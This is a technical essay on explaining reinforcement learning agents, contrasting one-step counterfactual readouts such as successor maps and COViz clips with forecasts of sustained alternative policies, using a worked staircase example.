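They conclude that no method can recover the expected future after training, so the agent has to record it while learning. The example supports this only for methods that use action values alone. Someone who also has the agent and a simulator can force the first action, let the agent continue, and watch where it goes.

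### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

The first test was simplified blackjack, in which the player can only take a card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). After 500,000 games, Yau and colleagues drew the belief map for hitting with a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7. The map has few visits at low totals, because fewer sequences of cards lead to them, and a peak at 20, because tens and face cards all count as 10. Yau and colleagues interpret this as an intention to keep hitting until the total is high enough.

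That describes the agent's policy well. But the map for hitting includes the agent's later decision to stick, so it doesn't show that a player who always hit would go bust in every game. Using the map to judge a policy of always hitting would make that policy look better than it is.

In the taxi game, a car has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in the trip, the belief map overlays several possible routes for both the outward and return journeys. As the car advances, the map shows only a single shortest path.

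Yau and colleagues also compare the best and second-best actions by subtracting one map from the other. In one state, this reveals two equally good routes, an example in a real agent of the ambiguity described in their proof. In another, they say that the second-best action would leave the car "stuck in the same state". "Stuck" suggests a lasting problem, but if the map has converged, a blocked move delays the agent by one step, after which the greedy policy chooses again from the same place.

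In the third game, cartpole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers divided the game's continuous states into 162 bins. The action values they recomputed from the belief maps matched the learned values, apart from rounding errors.

The supplement compares moving left with moving right in the same cartpole state for two agents trained by different methods. In one agent's map, moving right is better because moving left risks taking the cart to the edge. In the other's, moving left is better because moving right leads to states where the agent may fail. The physics is the same for both agents, but they have learned different things and behave differently after the move, so neither map shows whether moving right is a good idea in general.

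### How a belief map can differ from a simulation

A forward simulation runs the trained agent and records where it goes. A belief map contains what the agent learned to expect during training. Yau and colleagues list reasons the two may differ, including randomness, a change in the environment, biases in the learning rule and a replay buffer.

Cartpole has no randomness, so repeating a simulation gives the same path every time. But the agent sees only which bin the cart and pole are in, and small differences within a bin soon lead to different futures. Its belief map is therefore much more spread out than the simulated path.

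The blackjack experiments include a more useful disagreement. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games estimates a higher chance of going bust if it hits than a well-trained agent does, so it sticks too early. A simulation would show that it sticks early, and the belief map suggests the reason for this.

Suppose the staircase agent has learned to train at every step, and someone then bricks up the stairs above level 1, so that training there sends the agent back to level 0. The old belief map still accurately reflects what the agent learned, but it wrongly shows the agent reaching level 3. In a simulation of the changed stairs, the agent moves back and forth between levels 0 and 1.

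A simulation that forces the first action and then lets the agent follow its own policy answers the same question as a belief map, because both show a one-step deviation.

### When a good habit flatters the alternative

The always-resting agent made training look worse than it is. With a well-trained agent, the error is in the opposite direction. Given enough exploration, Q-learning on the staircase produces an agent that trains at every step. The table shows discounted visits from level 0, including the present state, as a belief map does.

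| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train now and always | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 26.45 |
| Rest once, then always train | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 6.56 | 23.81 |
| Always rest | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the agent's belief map for resting. Almost two-thirds of its weight is at the top of the stairs, but all of the reward comes from the training that follows the rest. Someone who reads the map as a forecast for an agent that always rests will wrongly conclude that resting is nearly as good as training.

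For any agent with an optimal policy, the action value of an alternative is the highest value any policy could achieve after that first action, so it can't be lower than the value of continuing in the alternative way. The one-step value may therefore greatly overstate how good a bad habit is, but it never understates it. Since people mostly want explanations of agents that perform well, overstatement may be the more common error.

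### Embedded self-predictions

A belief map doesn't affect what the agent does. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, instead built the predictions into the agent's action values. The designer chooses features that people can understand, such as damage to a base in a strategy game. One neural network predicts the discounted total of each feature after a given action. These predictions are general value functions, written here as the list F(s, a). A second network, C, combines them into the action value:

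Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a)).

The agent takes the action with the highest Q, and F's predictions are based on it doing the same at every later step. The policy and the predictions therefore depend on each other. Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version still converges to an optimal policy under certain conditions, including that the features are informative enough. Their neural-network agents did as well as standard ones in two control tasks and at least as well in a strategy game.

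To explain why the agent prefers a to b, the method subtracts one list of predictions from the other and gives each difference a weight. An explanation is "sound" if the weighted differences add up to exactly the gap between the two action values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σᵢ Wᵢ [Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b)].

For example, comparing the café agent's two rows shows that going to the library adds one library visit, worth 1, and removes one café visit, worth 0.5. The net gain of 0.5 equals the gap between the two action values, so the explanation is sound.

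The explanation also covers only one step, because both action values assume that the agent goes to the library from the next step on. Always going to the library is worth 5 more than always going to the café, and the explanation doesn't account for that difference.

If C isn't a simple weighted sum, the weights are harder to find. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of C along the straight line from one list of predictions to the other. Suppose there is only one feature, with predicted totals of 3 and 1, and C squares its input. The average slope between 1 and 3 is 4. Multiplying it by the difference between the totals, 2, gives 8, which is the difference between C's outputs, 9 − 1.

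When there are many features, the method shows only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If the contributions to a preference are 5, 3, 1 and −4, it shows only the 5, which is enough to outweigh the −4.

An explanation can be sound without being the only possible one, because with several features, many different sets of weights add up to the right total. It can also be sound when the agent's predictions are wrong, because the agent still based its preferences on them. One of the strategy-game agents, for example, predicted a negative number of surviving units.

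### A preference in a strategy game

The strategy game, Tug of War, runs in StarCraft II. It has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each of the two players has a base at their end of each lane. Before each wave of fighting, the players choose a lane and buy buildings there, which produce a new unit in every later wave. A player wins by destroying either enemy base, and a game lasts at most 40 waves.

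In one example, enemy units called Immortals threaten the agent's top base. The agent prefers to buy four Marine buildings and one Baneling building in the top lane. Lin and colleagues compare this with buying ten Marine buildings and one Baneling building in the bottom lane. The agent predicts that Immortals will do 80% damage to the top base if it buys in the bottom lane and almost none if it buys in the top lane. This difference contributes most to its preference.

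The 80% figure is for an agent that neglects the top lane for one wave and then returns to its usual play. The predicted damage is heavy even though the agent may defend the top lane in later waves, which is a strong argument against the purchase. The figure doesn't apply to a player who concentrates on the bottom lane throughout the game and might win there first.

A second example shows the effect of later choices more directly. A large enemy force is attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent has enough money to defend itself, but it buys a single Baneling building there and loses. It prefers this to a larger purchase in the same lane mainly because it expects its Banelings to do damage in the top lane. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a plan to save money for more Baneling buildings at the top. Much of the expected benefit of the small purchase therefore comes from purchases that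 the agent hasn't yet made. The explanation is sound, but the decision is a mistake, which the agent probably made because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

### Reward decomposition as the linear case

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed reward decomposition as an explanation method in 2019. It splits each action value into parts for different kinds of reward. Lin and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their model where the features are the kinds of reward and C adds them up with known weights.

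For the always-resting staircase agent, we could separate the cost of climbing from the reward at the top. The bars for training at level 0 would then be −1 for cost and 0 for reward. The reward bar is empty because the agent rests before it reaches the top, so it doesn't show that regular training brings no reward. If the agent always trains, the bars for the same action are −2.71 and 29.16.

### COViz: a clip of the road not taken

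*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the one-step deviation as a video. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its own policy. The video shows the original and alternative futures together. In the test environment, a simulated highway, a red rectangle marks the alternative and moves away from the agent's green car as the two futures diverge.

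Each alternative lasted seven steps in the user studies. According to the paper's pseudocode, the first step is the forced action and the agent chooses the other six. Amitai and colleagues explain that a shorter clip may end before the difference becomes visible, while a longer one gives more influence to later states. The discount factor creates the same trade-off in a successor map. The forced action takes up about 14% of the clip, compared with 10% of the weight in a normalised map with γ = 0.9.

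The agent's habit also made it harder to choose which moments to show. The researchers first considered states where the actions differed most in value, but there the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two futures looked almost identical. They instead ranked states by how much the agent's value estimates differed at the end of the two clips, and showed the top four for each agent. Viewers therefore saw deviations with unusually lasting effects.

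The paper defines the clip clearly and mentions that the agent returns to its policy. The list of contributions is less precise, describing COViz as showing trade-offs between "alternative courses of action that an agent considers". A course of action sounds like a plan, but only one action in the clip differs from the agent's policy. The agents in the study also chose by action values, so they didn't need to consider any seven-step sequence.

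### What the user studies tested

Amitai and colleagues trained three agents to drive on a highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenarios per agent and judged which of two rewards mattered more to that agent's behavior.

The first study recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 115 after exclusions. Each participant saw either COViz clips, reward-decomposition bars, both together, or only a summary of the agent's behaviour. The second study kept 49 of its 50 participants, and each saw the clips, the bars and the combination, each for a different agent. The table gives the average share of correct answers, with the size of each group in the first study.

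| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 (27 people) | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 (30 people) | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 (31 people) | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 (27 people) | 0.63 |

The clips and bars together did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001). The clips and the bars didn't differ significantly. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study found almost the same result without this problem.

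The results for the separate explanations are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but neither reached 0.5, the score that guessing would give if every question had two possible answers.

People's preferences didn't match their scores. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last. Some found the amount of information confusing. In the first study, participants were most satisfied with the summary without an explanation, although the differences weren't significant.

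Neither study tested whether viewers mistook the clip for a different driving style. The questions were about what the agent valued, and nobody had to predict how a car would drive if it always acted like the alternative. Participants in the second study had to pass a quiz on the instructions, but passing it doesn't show how they interpreted the clips afterwards.

Viewers can also answer correctly after misreading the clip. Suppose the alternative car moves out of the right-hand lane and comes straight back. A viewer who understands the clip will see the agent return after a forced move, and infer that it prefers the right-hand lane. Another viewer may see a driver with a different style who also ends up on the right, and reach the same answer. The agent's usual behavior is useful evidence for this task because its response to the forced move shows what it prefers. The same clip would mislead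 someone who wanted to know what a different driving style leads to.

We therefore don't know how common the misreading is. Yau and colleagues interpret their examples themselves, as do Lin and colleagues, who leave user studies to future work. Amitai and colleagues recognise the limitation behind the problem, which is that COViz changes only one action. They call this a vulnerability because the agent can often reverse the action's effect, and they suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

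### Later methods that change more than one action

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) took up that idea in *TalkToAgent*. They criticise COViz and similar methods for changing only one step. Their system uses language models to turn a person's question into a simulation. They tested it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of tanks at the right levels.

The system offers three kinds of alternative. A user can hold a pump at a chosen voltage for a period, ask for a general change such as "more conservative" behaviour, or ask for a different controller, which a language model then writes as code. In the published examples of all three, the change starts at 4,000 seconds and ends at 4,200, which is ten steps at one decision every 20 seconds. The original agent then resumes control.

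One of the example questions is "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" Most people would take "instead" to mean from now on. The simulation shows ten steps of the on-off controller followed by the agent's usual policy. Kim and colleagues trained their agent with a discount factor of 0.9, so those ten steps account for about 65% of the discounted future and the usual policy for the rest. Ten steps come much closer to what the question asks about than a single step would, and readers can see from the caption when the usual policy returns.

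"More conservative" behaviour is limited in a different way, because it only smooths out the original actions. At each step, the new voltage moves part of the way, for example 30%, from its previous value towards the one in the original sequence. A truly conservative controller would also respond to the new water levels that its own actions produced.

The best version of the system chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of the test questions. Most errors involved general descriptions of behaviour, such as "keep the same action", that also fitted one of the other two kinds. The score doesn't measure whether users understood how long the alternative would last.

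### Removing what the futures have in common

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) describes unusually clearly how actions are chosen after the first one, though it doesn't propose an explanation method. It defines an intervention as setting only the first action, with a fixed policy choosing all the later ones. It describes the result as independent of the reward but dependent on the policy.

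The model learns how each action's future differs from the average over all actions. For the café agent, the average of the two rows is 0.5 café visits and 9.5 library visits. The café action has an effect of +0.5 on café visits and −0.5 on library visits, and the library action has the opposite effect. The nine library visits that follow either action cancel out, so they don't count as an effect of the café action.

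This helps with part of the problem. The difference between the two effects is one visit, which is correct for a single trip, but regular café-goers and regular library-goers differ by ten visits. Removing the shared visits also makes it easier for readers to forget that the agent returns to its habit.

In the experiments, a simulated robot followed a random policy after its first action. The researchers made one copy of the robot for each possible first action, then gave every copy the same random sequence of later actions. This is a valid way to follow a random policy because such a policy ignores the robot's state. A policy that responds to the state might choose different actions in each copy.

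The model was almost always right about the best first action in a simple balancing task. In a walking task, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Chen and colleagues warn that task names such as "Walk" and "Run" don't show that the model can perform those tasks. The scores measure how well it picks one action before eleven random ones.

### A "what if" about the state

Some explanations use the same words for a question about the agent's situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that looks for a similar state in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Suppose a staircase agent rests at level 0 and trains at every higher level. Its resting could be explained by saying that it would have trained at level 1. We learn from this what triggers the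 choice, but not what training leads to.

The library includes four search methods, tested on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. All four found an alternative state for 99% of the decisions examined. One method looks for changes in the agent's past that would have led to a different decision, and another looks for changes in its future.

The paper introduces the idea with a walking robot that turns left because it would have fallen into a hole if it had "kept going straight". This describes the outcome of a different action, which the library's search methods don't look for. The example also leaves open how long the robot would keep going straight. A one-step deviation is enough to find a hole one step ahead. But if the hole is five steps ahead and the robot usually turns left, it will turn after one step straight, and its successor map for going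 straight may not include the hole.

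## How can expectations about a sustained alternative be obtained?

The successor map of an agent that always rests has no row for an agent that always trains, so a forecast of regular training has to come from another source. Computing that forecast requires a policy that specifies an action for every level of the staircase. "Always train" is such a policy, but "be more active" has to be turned into one first.

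### Turning a question into a policy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) take questions of the form "why this rather than that?" and build the policy from the "that", called the foil. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

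The method represents the foil as a second set of action values, Q_I, which favours going right in most places and going up beside a wall. It adds these to the agent's own learned values, Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

The agent then uses Q_f to choose actions in its usual way. It mostly does what the user described, but it can still choose something else if that brings enough long-term reward. Van der Waa's team prefers this to forcing the actions because the simulation then shows how this agent would carry out the request.

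The extra values fade with distance from the state where the user asked the question. At distance d, their weight is

w = exp(−(d/σ)²),

where the width σ is a setting. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ, so the foil agent gradually returns to its learned policy. The paper recommends simulating at least 3σ steps. A small σ is meant to give a brief deviation, and a large σ a lasting change.

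We can try a simplified version on the staircase, with d as the number of levels above the bottom. For the always-resting agent, training once has a value 1 lower than resting at levels 0 to 2, so suppose we add a bonus of 1.5w to the value of training. (The paper's formula for the bonus subtracts the two actions' rewards in the opposite order, which would penalise training here.) The agent then trains wherever the bonus is more than 1, and also at level 3, where training already has a higher value than resting.

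| Width σ | Bonus at levels 0, 1 and 2 | What the agent does from level 0 | Value without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50, 0.55, 0.03 | Trains once, rests once, repeats | −5.3 |
| 2 | 1.50, 1.17, 0.55 | Trains twice, rests once, repeats | −7.0 |
| 4 | 1.50, 1.41, 1.17 | Always trains | 26.45 |

A large σ gives regular training, as intended, but no σ gives a single session followed by permanent rest. The weight depends on where the agent is, so the agent starts training again whenever it drops back to level 0. This matters less in a grid where the agent keeps moving away from its starting point. On the staircase, we could fix this by making d the number of time steps since the question was asked. With σ = 1, the agent would then train once and rest permanently afterwards.

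To produce the explanation, the method simulates both policies and translates the states they visit into terms such as "next to a trap". It can then list the consequences of the learned policy that the foil wouldn't have.

### What people made of these explanations

In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations that covered a whole policy and gave plenty of information. However, van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple task, so explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial. The pilot recorded people's preferences and did not test how well they understood the alternative.

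Listing only the differences between two policies doesn't necessarily help either. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze. Complete explanations gave the agent's action in every situation, while contrastive ones gave it only where it differed from a policy that participants had memorised. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and there was no significant difference when they were longer. The study excluded 36 of its 87 recruits because they failed the practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find such tasks difficult. It also tested descriptions of an agent's actions rather than forecasts of their consequences.

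### Letting a program choose the alternative

When a user asks TalkToAgent, the system that explains the water-tank agent, for a different controller, one language model writes the code and another checks that it does what the user asked. If the code fails, a third model suggests a fix. Kim and colleagues tested ten such requests seven times each, allowing up to ten attempts per request. Using the third model reduced the number of both attempts and failures. But if the checking model misses a misunderstanding of the request, the system will accurately simulate the wrong policy.

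The other part of the evaluation was a qualitative review of example explanations. In one example, a water level first moves the wrong way after its target changes, and the user asks what "opposite" behaviour would do. The system reflects the agent's planned voltages around their starting value, so a planned rise of 1 volt can become a fall of 1 volt. In the resulting forecast, the wrong-way movement shrinks in the first tank but grows in a second, and control is worse overall. As with "more conservative" behaviour, the forecast is for adjusted voltages, not for a controller that reacts to the new water levels.

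*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) describes a program that looks for an alternative policy itself, so the user doesn't have to name one. It seeks a policy that gets more reward than the recorded behaviour while changing the actions as little as possible. To do this, it maximises G − λD, where G is the total reward, D is how far the new actions differ from the original ones, and λ is the weight given to that difference. In one example, a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses over an hour score 12.8 for blood-sugar control, and a slightly different sequence scores 13.7. The user can also fix the dose in certain situations, for instance to follow a doctor's instructions.

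This is a good way to find a modest improvement, but the penalty on D steers the search away from very different ways of behaving. A high λ can even favour a sequence that earns no more than the original, because the method encourages improvement without strictly requiring it.

### What would happen, and what the agent expects

Once we have a policy, we still need to decide whose forecast we want. Suppose the always-resting agent learned accurate map entries for every action, and someone then blocked the stairs above level 1, so that training at level 1 now carries a penalty of 1 and sends the agent back to level 0. We want to know the value of regular training from the bottom.

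If the agent trained at every step, it would lose 1 each time, for a total of −10. But its stored map still describes the open staircase, so someone who worked out the map's consequences would get 26.45. The agent may compute neither figure. If it only compares action values, its only number for training at level 0 is −1.

These methods answer different questions: what would happen, what the agent's stored information implies, and what the agent computes. Running the new policy in the real environment shows only what would happen. An accurate simulator does the same, but it needs many runs if events are random. The foil method is partly an exception because the agent's values help to choose the foil's actions. But a transition model, which researchers may have trained separately, predicts the consequences of those actions, so the predictions aren't evidence of what the agent expects.

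### Getting the staircase back out of the map

To find out what the agent's stored information implies, we can use the map itself. If it is an exact table with a row for every action in every state, it contains enough information to recover the environment. In matrix form, the recursion for the state-action map is

M(s, a, ·) = P(· | s, a)(I + γM^π),

where M^π is the habit's ordinary state map. Multiplying both sides by an inverse gives

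P(· | s, a) = M(s, a, ·)(I + γM^π)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because it equals I − γP_π. Applying it removes the later visits that the habit adds, leaving only the first transition. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) derives the equivalent formula for a map that also counts the present state.

On the staircase, every row of M^π is 10, 0, 0, 0, because the agent rests at level 0 from the next step on. The matrix I + γM^π is therefore:

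| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map's row for training at level 0 is 9, 1, 0, 0, the same as the level 1 row of this matrix. Multiplying that row by the matrix's inverse gives 0, 1, 0, 0, so training at level 0 leads to level 1 with certainty. The same calculation shows that training leads from level 1 to level 2, and from levels 2 and 3 to level 3.

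We can now put these transitions into a new matrix P_μ for the policy of always training, and calculate its map as P_μ(I − γP_μ)⁻¹. The level 0 row is 0, 1, 0.9 and 8.1, as expected. If we also know the reward for each move, we can calculate the figure of 26.45. The table that gave −1 for one session therefore contained all the information about movement needed for this calculation. Most of it was in the rows for training at levels 1, 2 and 3, so reading only the level 0 row would miss it.

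The calculation needs a complete table, the habit's exact probabilities and a matrix inversion, which takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. It also needs well-trained rows. The café agent's half-trained row of 0.27 and 2.4 gives a 27% chance of reaching the café and no chance of reaching the library. The missing 73% makes this error obvious, but other errors are harder to spot. At γ = 0.99, the row for training at level 0 should be 99, 1, 0, 0. If the agent has learned 99, 0, 1, 0 instead, 99% of the row's weight is in the right place, but the recovered staircase skips a level.

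The agent has stored enough information for someone to calculate the figure of 26.45, but this does not show that the agent expects regular training to be worthwhile.

### Why stored features are usually not enough

Large agents usually store successor features instead of a full table, and these often can't be reversed. Suppose the staircase agent stores just two features, "on the ground" for level 0 and "off the ground" for every higher level. Training once from any level then gives 9 for "on the ground" and 1 for "off the ground".

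A shorter staircase could end at level 1, where further training gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in place. On both staircases, the features are 9 and 1 for training once, and 10 and 0 for resting. But always training is worth 26.45 on the full staircase and −10 on the short one. No calculation can recover the right value from these features, because they are the same in both cases.

Lehnert and Littman illustrate the problem with a chain of three states, in which an agent moves from the first to the second to the third and then stays there, earning a reward each time it stays. If we merge the first two states, the merged state seems to lead sometimes to itself and sometimes to the third state, so we can no longer predict exactly when the reward will arrive. The apparent probabilities of these two transitions also depend on how often each of the two original states appears in the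 data.

Features can be enough if states that share them also behave alike. In another of Lehnert and Littman's examples, an agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Knowing the column is enough to predict the rewards from any sequence of actions, because the row doesn't affect them. Lehnert and Littman call such a representation reward-predictive and contrast it with one that only has to predict values under one policy. Two states can have the same value under that policy and still lead to very different futures under another.

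We could avoid the problem by giving every possible transition its own feature, a special case that *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes. The row for training at level 0 would then have a count of 1 for "trained at level 0 and arrived at level 1", and we could read the transition directly. But that takes 32 features for our four levels and two actions, and would take 400 million for 10,000 states and four actions.

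### Training a second map for the alternative

If the agent's own map isn't enough, researchers can train another from recorded data. The alternative is then the fixed target policy, as in McLeod and colleagues' work.

The recorded agent doesn't have to follow the alternative for long. On the staircase, one recorded training session at each level is enough for an exact table, and the four sessions can come from different climbs. This avoids the huge weights that off-policy evaluation gives to the few long stretches that happen to match the alternative. If the recorded agent trained with probability 0.5, we would expect about 60 training sessions at each of levels 2 and 3 in every 1,000 steps, while the record of an agent that always rests would contain no training sessions.

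With neural networks, predictions for rare actions can be badly wrong, as in the Atari experiments. Each new alternative also needs its own training run.

A map that researchers train this way estimates what would happen, not what the agent expects to happen. This holds even if the data come from the agent's own replay buffer, because the agent hasn't drawn the conclusion itself. If the second map gives 26.45 for regular training, we learn about the staircase but not about whether the agent expects training to be worthwhile.

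### Maps that take the policy as an input

One network can also learn predictions for many policies. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, describe universal successor features, an idea they credit to Borsa and colleagues. The network takes a state s, a first action a and a list of numbers z that represents the policy for the later steps. The first action and the later policy are separate inputs, so a user can vary them independently. For the staircase, an accurate network would imply these values at level 0:

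| First action | Policy given by z | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Always rest | −1 |
| Train | Always train | 26.45 |
| Rest | Always train | 23.8 |
| Rest | Always rest | 0 |

A user who wants expectations about regular training has to change z as well as the first action, because changing only the first action still gives a one-step deviation.

An agent can use such a network to make decisions through generalised policy improvement. It evaluates every first action followed by every policy in a chosen set, and takes the first action of the best combination. If the set contains both staircase policies, the agent compares all four values in the table and chooses to train. It has computed 26.45 itself, so an explanation of its choice can cite that figure as the agent's own expectation. If always training isn't in the set, the network may still be able to make a prediction for it, but the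 agent hasn't used that prediction to decide.

In the version that Nikulski and colleagues use, z represents the reward for which the policy is optimal, so a policy that isn't optimal for any available reward has no z. Predictions may also be poor for policies unlike those in the training data.

Their own method adds inputs that describe the environment's dynamics, and these can cause a similar confusion. If a user enters new dynamics for a prediction learned under old ones, the new dynamics apply exactly to the first transition only. Suppose the network has learned to predict the results of always training on the open staircase, and we use it to predict the results on the bricked-up staircase, starting from level 1. The first session sends the agent back to level 0, but the prediction for later steps is still based on open stairs. The result is −1 + 0.9 × 26.45 = 22.8, when the true value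 is −10. To predict the effect of a lasting change in the environment, the user has to change the dynamics behind the later steps too, just as a lasting change of behaviour requires a change of z.

Nikulski and colleagues prove a limit on how much this mismatch can harm the agent's choices. In grid tests with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, their method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a version of universal successor features. Those scores measure how well the agent acts, so they don't show how accurate its forecasts are for policies it doesn't choose.

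### Covering every policy at once

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) presents a method that calculates predictions for all possible policies together. Each policy has its own matrix of successor features, and the method stores the set of these matrices. It builds the set backwards from the end of the agent's future by combining each possible first action with every way of continuing that it has already found.

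This is useful when someone can't say exactly what "behaving differently" means, because the set gives the range of possible outcomes. On the open staircase, the value of a policy from level 0 can be anything from −7.9 to 26.45. An agent gets the lowest value if it climbs to level 3, rests before it collects any reward, and repeats the climb forever. The method can also check whether any policy would produce desired outcomes, such as a certain number of visits to the top, and find one if it exists.

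The method needs an accurate model of the environment, and the exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep only the most extreme points in a limited number of directions, which leaves a lasting error that shrinks as they store more points. They tested this on small problems, including an 18 × 18 grid, and say that their implementation doesn't scale to large, unknown environments. The results describe the model used, so if researchers supply that model, the range is their forecast rather than the agent's.

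### Joining the maps of several policies

If we have maps for a few policies, we can join them to make forecasts for an agent that switches between them. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this without further learning, for the same kind of random switching as in the café example.

Suppose the staircase agent trains for five steps on average (a switching probability α of 0.2) and then rests permanently. A visit during training counts only if the agent hasn't yet switched, so the training map needs a shorter horizon, with discount factor β = γ(1 − α) = 0.72. We draw one state from that map, then draw a second from the resting map, starting at the first state. The training state gets a weight of (1 − γ)/(1 − β), or 0.36, and the resting state gets the remaining 0.64. The joined map has 6.4 discounted visits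 to level 0, 1 to level 1, 0.7 to level 2 and 1.9 to level 3, and the policy is worth about 3.1.

Thakoor and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the maps' horizon. A long-horizon map is hard to learn but covers a lot of the future in one draw. A short-horizon map is easier to learn, but the agent has to join more of them, and errors can build up. If each map covers a single step, joining them can evaluate any sequence of actions, but this is ordinary step-by-step simulation.

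*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* extends the method so that each policy in the sequence can last for a different average time. It trains one network for each family of policies, with 3 million training steps per network, on data that other policies may have produced. The agent compares 256 or 1,024 possible sequences before it acts. This raised the best policy family's success rate from 42% to 79% in the hardest maze and from 24% to 67% in a task with four cubes.

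Good planning, however, doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The paper also tests an extra training rule that makes short-horizon and long-horizon predictions agree. For one policy family in the hardest maze, the rule cut long-horizon prediction error by 28%, partly because fewer predicted paths went through walls. But planning success hardly changed, because the agent planned over shorter horizons, where the original predictions were already good enough to rank the options. A high success rate is therefore not enough to show that the model accurately predicts where a sustained alternative leads.

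The available policies also limit which alternatives can be forecast. Joining maps for different routes through a maze can forecast a new combination of those routes, but not a way of moving that none of the policies contains.

An agent that plans like this computes expectations about alternatives that last for many steps, at least for the sequences it compares. But it may not carry out the sequence it picks, because after taking the first action and following the first policy for a while, it can plan again from the state it has reached. Its forecast for that sequence assumes that it will stick to the plan, so the forecast may not describe what the agent goes on to do.

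## How can one test which question a readout answers?

A list of figures labelled "training at level 0" doesn't specify what the agent does next, and if a neural network produced the figures, there may be no formula to check. On the staircase, we can test which later behaviour the figures assume, because the two possible rows are very different. The row is 9, 1, 0, 0 (visits to levels 0 to 3) for one training session followed by rest, and 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1 for always training.

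### Change the habit and leave the stairs alone

Suppose the always-resting agent starts training at level 1 but still rests everywhere else. The sustained forecast stays at 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1, because always training leads to the same places as before. The one-step row changes from 9, 1, 0, 0 to 8.1, 1, 0.9, 0, because an agent that is made to train once at level 0 now trains again at level 1 before it rests.

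The change has to be at a level the agent reaches after the first action. If the agent took up training at level 2 or 3 instead, the one-step row would also stay the same, because the agent would still go straight back down from level 1.

A learned readout may also fail to change because it is out of date. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simulates an agent that learns a successor map of a grid and then meets a new barrier. The researchers repeatedly place the agent beside the barrier, which corrects the map there but not further back along the route. When the agent returns to the start, it heads for the barrier again.

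The same thing can happen on the staircase. The agent's one-step row stays at 9, 1, 0, 0 until someone makes the agent train at level 0, however often it practises at level 1. Until then, the row looks like a forecast that doesn't depend on the habit. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 22 forced sessions to move the row 90% of the way to its new values. An agent that recalculates its map before each decision, from a model of the stairs and a record of its own recent choices, doesn't need this retraining.

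People show a similar lag. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad's team in which participants learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the transitions, and participants relearned only the second half of each sequence before choosing between the two starting points. Participants adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed, as we would expect if they relied partly on a stored map. They also did worse when a new reward required a different policy, because a map stored under the old policy gives little weight to states that policy avoided.

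We can also run the opposite experiment, keeping the habit but bricking up the stairs above level 1, to rule out an out-of-date readout. After retraining, a one-step row should stay at 9, 1, 0, 0, and a sustained forecast should change to about 4.7, 5.3, 0, 0. A readout that changes in neither experiment probably needs more retraining.

### Compare the readout with forced simulations

With a simulator, we can have the agent train once and then follow its habit in one run, and train at every step in another. The normalised maps are (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) for the first run and (0, 0.1, 0.09, 0.81) for the second. Their total variation distance is 0.9, and they overlap only in the first arrival at level 1. A readout less than 0.45 from one map must be more than 0.45 from the other, so a close match to one rules out a close match to the other. Each run should last at least 44 steps, after which less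 than 1% of the discounted weight remains.

The two simulations must differ for the chosen action. If the agent already trains at every level, training once and always training are the same. Resting would work for that agent, because resting once and always resting are again 0.9 apart.

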